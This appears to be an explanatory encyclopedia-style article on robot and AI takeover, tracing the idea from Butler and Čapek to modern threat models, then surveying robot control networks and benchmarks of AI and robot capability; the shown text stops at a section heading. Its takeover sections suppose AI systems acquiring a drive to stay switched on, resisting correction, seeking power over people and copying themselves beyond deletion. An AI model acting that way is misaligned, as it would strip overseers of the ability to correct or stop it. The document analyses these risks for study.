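# Robots with computer brains and the risk of machines taking over

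## The idea of robots that replace and overrule people

A robot takeover is a hypothetical event in which machines built to work for people end up holding power over them. A computer running artificial intelligence (AI) takes the place of the human brain, and a machine with motors, cameras and hands takes the place of the human body. If the computer can do any thinking job that a person can, and can steer bodies that do any physical job, then employers, armies and governments could manage without human staff. The worry is that nobody would then have to listen to the people whose work is no longer needed, and that the AI systems doing the work might end up making the decisions.

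Computer intelligence and robot bodies can exist separately, as in a chess program, which has no body, or a welding arm in a car plant, which has almost no intelligence. Engineers use the term "physical AI" for AI systems that act directly on the world through machines such as robots, drones and vehicles. Much of the argument about takeover is about whether it would require physical AI, since a program with an internet connection can send messages and move money without a body.

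### Where robots resemble people and where they do not

Engineers give some robots, called humanoids, a roughly human shape and reach so that they can work in places built for people. Homes, hospitals and workshops have stairs, door handles and tools that suit a body of a certain height with two hands. A firm that wants to automate such a place can rebuild it around special machinery, or it can bring in a humanoid robot meant to fit the place as it stands. The robot would do the same task as the person before it, with the same screwdriver, at the same bench. It does not need a face or feelings, and it might do the job better with wheels than with legs.

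Robots differ most from people in that their skills can be copied. An electrician spends years learning the trade, and the next apprentice has to start from nothing. What an AI system has learned is stored in a file of numbers, which its owner can copy to a thousand robots of the same make. A skill that one robot learns on Monday can be in the whole fleet on Tuesday. Faults and an intruder's tampering can spread the same way. Robot bodies can't be copied like this, because every extra arm takes metal, motors and a factory to put them together.

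A robot also needs no sleep, though it has to stop for charging and repairs. If it ran around the clock, it would work 168 hours a week, compared with an employee's forty. A nerve cell fires at most about 200 times a second, while a typical computer processor runs through about two billion cycles in that time. This does not mean the computer thinks ten million times faster, because a brain has billions of cells working at once.

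Hunger, fear and ambition helped our ancestors to survive and have children, so natural selection kept these drives. No machine has that ancestry, and nothing in a processor or a motor favours staying switched on over being switched off. But developers no longer write out the behaviour of an AI system line by line. They train it, adjusting its numbers until its output scores well, and training may produce something that works like a drive although nobody asked for one. This could include a drive to stay switched on, since that helps with almost any task.

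### How the idea developed

Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, who helped to found computer science and the study of automatic control, both referred to the English writer Samuel Butler. In June 1863, while living in New Zealand, Butler wrote *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press. It applied the reasoning of Charles Darwin's book on the origin of species, then less than four years old, to machines. Butler argued that machines had developed from the lever to the great steamships much as animals had developed from simpler animals, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. Engineers were giving machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would be to them what intellect had been to humans. He concluded that people were "creating our own successors".

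Butler expected machines to keep people rather than massacre them, much as people keep horses and dogs. People would live rather comfortably, because machines would need them for feeding, repairs and above all building new machines. If mankind died out, the machines would fare at least as badly as a nation that had lost all its livestock. This protection would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves. Meanwhile, people would lose control day by day as more and more of them spent their lives tending machines. Butler closed by demanding the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, our servitude had already begun. It is hard to say how seriously he meant any of this. In another letter two years later, he described machines as extensions of the human body and a good influence on it.

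The Czech playwright Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot", from *robota* (forced labour), in his 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. The play's robots are artificial workers made of flesh rather than metal, in a factory that mixes their substance in vats and spins their nerves in a mill. One robot replaces two and a half workmen, and in fifteen years the price has fallen from ten thousand dollars to a hundred and fifty. The managers look forward to a world without poverty or toil. But first American workers smash the robots, people arm the robots against the workers, and governments begin to buy robots as soldiers. Human births stop. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, and governments and manufacturers keep ordering more robots.

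By the time the robots revolt, they outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. They seize firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships, and kill everyone except one builder. Čapek attributes the revolt to a company scientist who secretly made a few hundred robots more like human beings. The ringleaders came from this group, and one of them announces that he wants to be master over people. The victorious robots face extinction because the manager's wife has burned the secret formula for making more of them, and even the best wear out after about twenty years. The plot uses Butler's point about reproduction. Čapek was impatient with critics who dwelt on the machines. "I was much more interested in men than in Robots," he replied, as quoted on Seton Hill University's web page about the play, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*.

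For the next thirty years, the subject appeared mostly in fiction, including Isaac Asimov's stories about law-abiding robots. Turing (1951) then treated it as a forecast in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He asked his listeners to suppose that thinking machines were possible and to consider the consequences. Such machines would not die, and they could converse with each other to sharpen their wits. At some stage, he concluded, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler had included his early ideas. Bodies play no part in Turing's reasoning, and he did not describe how the machines would take control.

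Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that people may not step in in time because machines can act too fast. He first disputed the common belief that a machine must stay subject to its maker because nothing comes out of it that the maker did not put in. His counterexample was a checkers (draughts) program that studied the record of past games and changed the weight it gave to pieces and positions. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener allowed that people might always come to understand a machine eventually, but if it acts faster than its owner can follow, the owner may find out what is wrong only when the damage is done. For example, a bottle factory set to maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

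Wiener concluded from this that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He also saw a contradiction in wanting a perfect servant, which he compared with wanting a clever slave, because "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had served as chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, added the idea of runaway machine improvement in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* he defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.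 The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. People who quote Good often leave out this condition. Even so, the paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early.

Turing and Good had written about minds, but the roboticist Hans Moravec again considered minds and bodies together in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that machines would sooner or later know enough to handle "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help", which would remove Butler's limit. He called this a genetic takeover. Human culture, which had always depended on living people to carry it, would pass from one generation of machines to the next. In the preface to a later book, Moravec (1998) recalled having forecast humanlike performance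 in personal computers costing ten thousand dollars within forty years, or by about 2028. He welcomed the prospect. A description carried by the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, presents *Mind Children* as an invitation to imagine a wonderful "postbiological future" rather than a warning of takeover.

Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, intended *March of the Machines* (1997) as a warning. He argued that businesses would automate because it was profitable, and that armies would give weapons more and more independence because their rivals were doing the same. In his account, the machines need not want power at the start. If some modify themselves, those that develop a will to survive will be the hardest to turn off. This is Butler's evolutionary argument, with competition between firms and between states driving the process. Critics received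 the book badly. Its blurb promised robots with the brain power of cats within five years, and John Durant replied in the *New Statesman* that computers are expressions of human power and that "we use the machines; they don't use us."

### What takeover and loss of control mean

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, not people, hold decisive power over what happens in the world. It is the extreme form of loss of control, which covers any case in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. For example, a program that kept copying itself from server to server faster than anyone could delete it would be a loss of control, even though it might have no power over anything important.

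Specialists do not agree on what "loss of control" means. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, surveyed the literature and complained that writers who discuss loss of control at length often never explain what control is. Most of these writers mean control of the AI system itself, which is lost when human oversight fails to hold the system back or the system acts to undermine that oversight. Chin and colleagues instead define control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook is still hungry, so his power over the field has not given him what he wanted.

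Under that definition, people could lose control without any machine gaining it, for example if AI systems disrupted the food supply so badly that nobody could run it. Control also comes in degrees and depends on whose control is at issue and at what level, so losing control of a minor matter need not mean losing control of major ones. Chin and colleagues say that, under their definition, the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time, and that AI far below superhuman level can bring it about. That makes the definition too broad for the question of takeover. Their survey does show a gap in the usual reasoning, though. Authors often imply that losing control of an AI system leads to losing control of the world, but it is not always clear how.

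Machines could take power suddenly or gradually. In Čapek's play, machines that had obeyed for years seize the ships and radio stations within days. Butler described a gradual loss, in which people hand over one task after another, each time for a sensible reason, until they can no longer take the tasks back. Researchers now call this gradual disempowerment, and it does not require hostile machines.

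People could also use machines to seize power. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and a force of obedient robots would remove that check. In *R.U.R.*, before the robots revolt, robot infantry fires on a crowd in Madrid that has risen against the government, leaving nine thousand people dead or wounded. This is not an AI takeover, because people still give the orders, but it could lead to one. If a government builds a robot army to suppress its own population, an AI system might one day turn that army against the government.

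### The scenario as five links

The complete scenario, from robot workers to rule by machines, is a chain of five claims.

1. Minds that can do the work. AI systems come to do all the thinking work that people do, including research, engineering and management.
2. Bodies that can do it. Robots and other machines, under the direction of those systems, come to do all the physical work, in unfamiliar places as well as on the factory floor.
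3. Enough bodies to manage without people. There are so many of these machines that mines, power stations, chip plants and repair shops run with no human hands, and the AI systems could maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if every human died.
4. Systems that act to gain control. Some AI systems pursue power over people, or resist correction, whether as an end in itself or as a means to something else.
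5. People unable to stop them. Safeguards, laws, rival machines and the off switch all fail, or people use them too late.

Some versions of the scenario do not require all of its elements. Machines could begin to seize control through computer networks alone, and would need robot bodies only when they had to keep their own power stations and chip plants running. People could also lose control gradually without any system trying to take it. In versions where a dictator controls the machines, they only need to follow orders.

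## How a computer controls a robot body

A robot told to put a cup in a sink has to turn that sentence into electric current in its motors. It must find the cup in its camera images, choose a first step, move an arm along a suitable path, and adjust if the cup slips. Engineers used to write separate programs for these jobs. Many now train a single neural network to do most of them, usually starting from one that has already learned from text and pictures on the web. Progress in chatbots therefore helps robots too, although some of the hardest problems with robot bodies have little to do with language.

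### From a sentence to a motor

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops AI for robots, describes a robot that tidies kitchens and bedrooms it has never been in. The robot has a wheeled base, a torso that slides up and down, and two arms that end in two-fingered grippers. It has one camera facing forwards and one facing backwards on its body, a camera on each wrist, and sensors that measure the positions of its joints. The robot's neural network, also called π0.5 ("pi oh five"), takes in the pictures, the joint positions and an instruction in ordinary words.

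If the instruction is "place the dishes in the sink", the network first outputs the next small step in words, such as "pick up the cup". The network has learned from captioned pictures which parts of an image go with which words, so it needs no separate program to recognise objects. It then uses the small step as its instruction and outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of movement commands. Each command is a list of 18 or 19 numbers that set target positions for the arms, grippers and torso and target speeds for the base. The robot carries out fifty commands a second.

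A simple control program then compares the measured position of each joint with the target and drives the motor harder when the gap is larger, with some damping so that the arm doesn't overshoot. Physical Intelligence put no path planner or collision check between the network and this program, so if the network outputs a path that runs through the tap, the arm will try to follow it. Once the gripper holds the cup, the network generates the next step, and the cycle repeats until the dishes are in the sink.

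*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later network from the same company that outputs fifty commands at a time, or one second of movement on most of the robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them and then switches to a newly computed chunk, so it revises its movement only two or three times a second. If somebody moves the cup between these updates, the arm keeps reaching for the old place for a fraction of a second. Computing a chunk also takes time, so the engineers simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training, which taught the network to join each new chunk smoothly to the movement already under way.

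### Planning slowly and moving fast

A network that can interpret both camera images and written instructions is large, and large networks are too slow to control a finger's movements. Most designers therefore use two networks. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a robot model from the chip maker NVIDIA in which a vision-language model with 1.34 billion adjustable numbers processes the images and the instruction ten times a second. A smaller network uses its output and the robot's joint positions to produce 120 motor commands a second. Computing a chunk of 16 commands takes about 64 milliseconds, and carrying them out takes about 133 milliseconds, so the next chunk can be ready before the robot runs out of commands.

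Other companies use similar rates. In Figure AI's *Helix*, a model for the upper body of a humanoid, the slow level runs seven to nine times a second and the fast one 200 times. That may be too few corrections to keep a walking humanoid from falling. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a successor that controls the whole body and adds a third level, which runs a thousand times a second and handles balance and contact. Earlier humanoids often had one program for walking and another for grasping, and had to stop and steady themselves whenever they switched between them.

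The two levels can also be separate models, and the planner can then be a general-purpose language model. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, tried this in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in which a simulated robot does a hundred household jobs. They had trained their own network to control the robot, but on 14 of the jobs they used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra instead, which controlled the robot by calling software tools for looking and moving. The contest scores each job by the share of its goals that the robot achieves. On those 14 jobs, Astra averaged 0.639 and their own network averaged 0.108.

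The team picked these jobs because Astra had done better on them in trials, so the comparison is tilted in Astra's favour. Astra had also practised on other versions of the same jobs, and none of this work used a real robot. Even so, a general-purpose model beat a network that had learned from demonstrations of the same jobs. As AI systems get better at office work, they may therefore also get better at planning for robots with little extra effort, but the fast level still has to learn from movement.

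### What the network learns from

π0.5, GR00T N1 and Helix are vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take camera images and an instruction and output movement commands for a robot. Their makers start with a vision-language model, which has learned from the web what objects such as cups and sinks look like, and train it further on records of robots at work.

Most of these records come from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot from a distance. A computer stores the pictures, the joint positions and the operator's commands at each moment. Training then adjusts the network until it assigns a high probability to the commands the operator gave in the same situation. The network learns to imitate the operator but gets no explanation of the operator's choices, such as why they took a cup by the handle.

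The network can produce a chunk in two ways. The first is to compress the commands into a limited set of symbols, or tokens, and predict them one at a time, as a chatbot predicts words. Networks learn quickly this way, but generating tokens one by one takes too long for a moving robot. The second is flow matching, which turns random noise into a smooth movement in a few steps. Black and colleagues used tokens for the first phase of training and then added flow matching.

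For flow matching, the computer takes a chunk *a* from a demonstration and a chunk ε of random numbers of the same size. It mixes them in a proportion *t* between 0 and 1, where 1 means pure noise and 0 means the demonstrated movement. The network receives the mixture, the proportion and the observation *o*, which stands for the pictures, joint positions and instruction. It has to output the direction that leads from the movement to the noise. In the notation of Larchenko and colleagues, the error for one example is

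$$L = \left\lVert\, v_\theta\big(t\varepsilon + (1-t)a,\; t,\; o\big) - (\varepsilon - a) \,\right\rVert^2$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the network's output, θ is its adjustable numbers, and ε − *a* is the correct direction. The formula squares the distance between the output and the correct direction. Training makes this squared distance as small as possible on average, over all the demonstrations and many random choices of ε and *t*.

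To produce a movement, the computer starts from pure noise and moves away from it in small steps. Suppose that a joint should go to 30 degrees and the random starting value is −10. The correct direction toward noise is −10 − 30 = −40, and subtracting it from −10 gives 30. The network has no demonstration to look up, so its first estimate of the direction is rough, but later estimates improve as the noise decreases. π0.5 takes ten steps, π0.7 five and GR00T N1 four.

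The noise is useful because there is often more than one good movement. If a bowl stands in front of the cup, some operators reach around it on the left and others on the right. A network that gave only the average of these movements would send the arm into the bowl. With flow matching, one random start leads to a reach around the left and another to a reach around the right.

A robot trained only by imitation also copies its operators' hesitations and mistakes. Reinforcement learning can improve its performance. The robot tries a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence presented π*0.6, a version of its model that had become faster and more reliable through this kind of training.

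Real robots are slow at trial and error, and they break things, so much reinforcement learning takes place in simulation. According to Figure AI, as reported by the French website Aruco, the company trained the fastest level of Helix 02 using more than a thousand hours of recorded human motion and more than 200,000 simulated environments, and the resulting network replaced about 109,500 lines of handwritten code. Nobody can predict how such a network will behave by reading it line by line, as an engineer could with the old code.

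### The training mixture of π0.5

People who write about π0.5 often repeat that 97.6 per cent of its training examples came from something other than its own kind of robot doing housework. The number is in the paper, but it applies only to the first of two training phases. In that phase, the directly relevant part was about 400 hours of wheeled robots doing household tasks in about a hundred homes. The rest came from several sources:

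- robot arms on fixed mounts in a wider range of homes, which were easier to carry around
- many types of robot doing jobs in laboratories, including some with no connection to tidying, such as grinding coffee beans
- examples in which the network had to name the next small step
- web pictures with captions, questions or labelled objects

The second phase was shorter and concentrated on homes. Black and colleagues left out the laboratory recordings and kept only successful attempts below a certain length. They also added sessions in which an expert steered the robot with words, one small step at a time.

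The company tested whether the foreign material helped by training versions without parts of it and trying them in mock homes. Leaving out the data from either the fixed arms or the laboratory robots made the results clearly worse. Leaving out web pictures made no significant difference to the household tasks, but it made the robot much worse at picking out kinds of object it had not met in training. A network trained on data from the test homes, but without the mixed first phase, did far worse than the full π0.5, which had no training data from those homes. The company ran these tests itself, with ten trials for each task and version, so small differences mean little, but the gaps in this last comparison were large.

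A skill learned on one type of robot can help other types, as well as identical copies. If this holds widely, every robot that records its work, whoever built it, adds to the useful experience that other robots can draw on.

### The models of 2026

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence presented in April 2026, has about five billion adjustable numbers. The main change from π0.5 is in the prompt. During training, each recording came with labels for its speed, for its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and for any mistake in it. This allowed Ai and colleagues to train on failed attempts and on the practice runs of older models without teaching the robot to fail. In use, they simply ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. The network can also receive a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which a separate image generator draws. Such a picture can show how to hold a fridge door, which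 the words "open the fridge door" leave open.

In the company's tests, this one network made espresso, folded laundry and built boxes about as well as older versions that had each been specialised for a single job through reinforcement learning. It also folded a shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although its training data had no examples of those arms folding laundry. It did this about as well as expert operators who were steering the arms through the task for the first time. It still needed help with some new appliances. It loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer by following a person's conversational, step-by-step instructions, and the engineers could then use that coaching to train it to do the task alone.

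*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that uses separate models for planning and movement, as the company's earlier *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) did. The reasoning model talks to people, plans tasks that last several minutes and tracks progress, while the action model moves the robot. The action model can control a whole humanoid, including a five-fingered hand with 22 independent movements, whereas its predecessors controlled only the upper body. A smaller version runs on the robot without an internet connection and can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

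These systems are hard to rank because each company chose its own tasks. NVIDIA, Skild AI and Generalist AI also released robot models in 2026, which *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists as GR00T 1.7, S1 and GEN-1.5. Most of the designs start with a model trained on web data, train it further on robot recordings, and use a slower part to guide a faster one.

Robots differ in where their computing happens. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began offering a service in which its data centres run the model and the customer supplies the robot. Many robots in different places could then depend on one company's computers, and an intruder or a faulty update there could affect them all. A robot that runs its model on board avoids this dependence, but nobody can stop it by cutting its connection.

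### Where the chain breaks

Robot movement data is scarce. Language models could learn from text already on the web, but there was no similar supply of recorded joint angles from humanoid robots. Recordings from one robot also work poorly for training another with different arms or sensors. Recording an hour of teleoperation takes a person at least an hour, and NVIDIA had only 88 hours of its own teleoperation data for GR00T N1. Its engineers used a video generator to turn these into 827 hours of artificial robot video. They also used a simulator to create variations of a small set of human demonstrations, which produced the equivalent of 6,500 hours of demonstrations in 11 hours of computing.

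Some companies are now collecting much more real-world data. *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites a July 2026 paper on the model Xiaomi-Robotics-1, whose title refers to more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings. But more data may not be enough. The BEHAVIOR Challenge supplied about 1,950 hours of demonstrations for its hundred jobs, and Larchenko and colleagues still fully completed only 27.3 per cent of the attempts, even with help from Astra.

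Another weakness of π0.5 is that it has no sense of touch. A person feels a wet cup begin to slip and tightens their grip before seeing anything, but π0.5 can react only when the slip shows up in its camera pictures or joint positions. The robot's own arm may block the cameras' view, as happened when π0.5 had to wipe up a spill.

Engineers are working on adding touch to the models that control robots. Bit Rebels' *Helix 02*, a blog article, lists touch sensors in the fingertips among the inputs to Figure AI's model. *Contact-Aware Modality Augmentation for Fine-Tuning Robot Foundation Policies* (2025) added measurements of contact force to the training data for GR00T. But most existing recordings contain pictures and joint positions, and web video cannot record what a hand felt. People rely heavily on their fingertips to tie a bin bag or seal a ziplock bag, and Google's robot still failed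 at each task more often than not, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

Simulation can make up for missing data only where it resembles reality. A simulator handles a rigid box well because a few equations describe how it moves. Cloth, liquids and heaps of loose objects are much harder. NVIDIA's engineers describe tipping the contents of a mesh cup into a bin as very challenging to simulate, and they used generated video instead. But generated video can look convincing and still break the laws of physics. If the friction in a simulator is slightly wrong, a robot may learn a grip that works in simulation but drops a real cup. Engineers often guard against the errors they have thought of by varying friction and weight at random during training, so that the robot can't rely on one exact value. The same difficulty exists outside robotics. Lee,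 Su and colleagues (2026) note in *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* that models trained on one machine or factory often do poorly on another.

Small errors also build up over a long task. Suppose that putting away the dishes takes twenty steps, that a failure at any step ruins the job, and that the steps succeed or fail independently. If each step works 99 per cent of the time, the robot has a 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, chance of finishing the job. If each step works 95 per cent of the time, that chance falls by more than half, to 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

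In practice, one error often makes the next more likely. A robot that has learned by imitation performs best in situations that its operators encountered during demonstrations. If it holds a cup at a slightly wrong angle, it may be in a position that no demonstration covered, which makes its next movement more likely to go wrong. Physical Intelligence's model π0.5 sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away, perhaps because it kept little record of what it had just done. The company has since given its models a longer memory, for tasks that take more than ten minutes.

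However, a robot can often try again. If a robot with a 95 per cent chance of success at each step notices every failure and can retry once with the same odds, both attempts at a step fail only once in 400 times. The twenty-step job then succeeds about 95 per cent of the time. This depends on the robot noticing the failure, and Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes knowing when a task is done as one of the hardest problems in robotics. It also depends on the kind of failure, since a robot can pick up a dropped spoon but cannot repair a broken glass.

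The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* reports that in Figure AI's demonstration of Helix 02, a robot emptied and refilled a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes, without human help. If each action had a 99 per cent chance of success, a robot that could not retry would complete all 61 only about 54 per cent of the time. One successful run therefore does not show that the robot can do the task reliably.

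## How much human work machines can do today

By November 2026, AI systems could finish some computer tasks that take a skilled person a working week. Robots were much further behind. Two researchers who reviewed the evidence in February 2026 found that no robot had cleaned a whole kitchen after a meal. The takeover scenario requires machines to do both computer and physical work, because AI systems that could design a power station but not repair one would still depend on people.

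### Work on a screen

The best-known measure of AI work comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. Its staff give models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and measure or estimate how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR published an update with longer tasks on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, using figures from the news site The Information, that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models have reached about a working week and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

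These figures are rough. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could set an upper limit. In the January 2026 version of the test, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. A model with a one-week horizon also fails half of the tasks that take a person a week. Unlike much office work, most of METR's tasks had clear goals and answers that a program could check.

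The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi complains of a similar weakness in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. He finds that it can solve extremely hard problems but is poor at working out what the user wanted.

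AI companies have started to publish figures on how well their systems do the companies' own research, although outsiders cannot check them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps with little human input, completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. Work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

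In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such figures to argue that METR's test makes AI look far more capable than it is. He calculates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon on real research tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's test are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Even after allowing for a tenfold difference, the benchmark estimates would still be three or four times too high. Naam raised the 16-minute figure to account for unclear or impossible requests, so its exact value is uncertain, but it is hard to dispute that the benchmark estimates are too high.

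AI also seems to be speeding up AI research, though it is hard to tell by how much. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's conclusions, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) mentions critics who doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation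 it needs.

### Work in the physical world

Robotics has no equivalent of METR's chart. Robot tests need either large simulations or real machines, and with real machines someone has to put the objects back after every attempt. Research teams can also game the tests. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes teams that volunteered to judge robots for a shared test called RoboArena but often didn't finish their assigned comparisons.

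Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, assessed robots on 14 concrete tasks for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They drew on papers, company demonstrations, commercial use and interviews with roboticists. They counted only robots that work without human control, which excludes most industrial robots, since these repeat a scripted movement or have a person steering them. For each task, they assessed the best robot of any shape on its success rate, its speed compared with a person, its cost, and its ability to cope with unfamiliar places and objects, which they call transfer. They then gave the task one of five grades.

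| Grade | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Robots do it commercially and it pays | Picking and placing varied warehouse items; navigating underwater |
| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Delivering food; transporting a person inside a large building |
| Validated in lab | Mostly works in controlled settings | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
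| Significant limits in lab | Single skills work, with severe restrictions | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task work | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Warehouses suit robots because the owner can arrange the whole building around them. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm on a fixed mount, moves goods as varied as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls for a person when it can't handle an item. People stay out of the zone where it works. Stretch, a robot from Boston Dynamics, unloads heavy boxes from containers apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, and possibly 99.9 per cent.

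Moving around is easier for robots than handling objects because it requires less precision. A robot can cross a room despite an error of ten centimetres, but the same error would make its hand miss a glass. Thousands of driverless trucks from Caterpillar and Komatsu already haul material in remote mines with little supervision. Delivery robots bring meals to paying customers in a few cities, but only within small zones, and the wheeled ones sometimes get stuck in the middle of the road.

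The tasks in the middle of the table show how much a robot's success depends on the variety of items it handles. Robots from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels, which are all alike, for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 per cent met the quality standard. Physical Intelligence's robots fold many kinds of clothes. The company reports 95 per cent success on T-shirts and shorts and 75 per cent on harder items such as jeans, which take its robots at least ten times as long as they take a person. Rivière and Denain still rate laundry highly because Physical Intelligence's robots have folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home they had never been in. For most other tasks, nobody has shown that a robot can do the same job in a different place.

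People still do most of the work in the tasks at the bottom of the table. The closest thing to a robot that assembles furniture can hold and position one type of wooden plank while a person drives in all the screws. A robotic kitchen called Zippy cooks meat for professional chefs, who peel and cut the ingredients first. One robot could drop a trash bag into an outdoor bin and another could carry a bag out of a building by elevator, but neither had taken the bag out of its indoor bin or tied it shut.

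Robots in these tests were typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain do not see this as the main obstacle, because a robot can work about 20 hours a day. At a third of human speed, it would do almost seven hours of human work daily, close to a normal shift, though at a tenth it would do only two.

Newer models have appeared since February, so some of these grades may now be too low. Stanford University's annual AI Index gives a similar picture of the home, where robots fail about 88 per cent of tasks, according to *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). The Index itself (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that AI agents on computers fail roughly one attempt in three. The tests are different, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but the gap is very wide.

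### How to read a robot video

A humanoid robot finished the 2026 Beijing half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, averaging about 25 kilometres an hour and beating the fastest human time by several minutes. The robot ran on a mapped track and had a support crew. Its time is good evidence that robot legs can keep up a fast pace for most of an hour. It is weak evidence that a robot could find its way through an unfamiliar building or get through a working day with nobody there to fix it, and the race did not require the robot to pick anything up.

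A robot in a household demonstration may be under a person's remote control. 1X has shown Neo, the home robot it sells, watering plants, but Rivière and Denain think that somebody was probably controlling it. Robots doing real work can also need remote operators. Loki Robotics says that its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but acknowledges that people had to take over in many unusual situations.

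Repeated takes can make an unreliable robot look reliable. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52 per cent of the time on a set of difficult household tasks, including turning a key in a lock. If a robot with that success rate makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.48⁵, or about 97 per cent, so a company that films all five will almost always have a success to publish. This is why Rivière and Denain give weight to an uncut hour-long video of a Figure AI humanoid sorting packages with a claimed accuracy of 95 per cent. The robot was about four times slower than an average worker, which a short clip could have hidden. Companies often speed up their footage, by as much as ten times for bedroom tidying.

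The setting of a demonstration can also make the task easier. In the demonstration with the key, the robot turned it the right way round without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably trained on that same lock and might not be able to open a different one.

### Are hands or software the obstacle?

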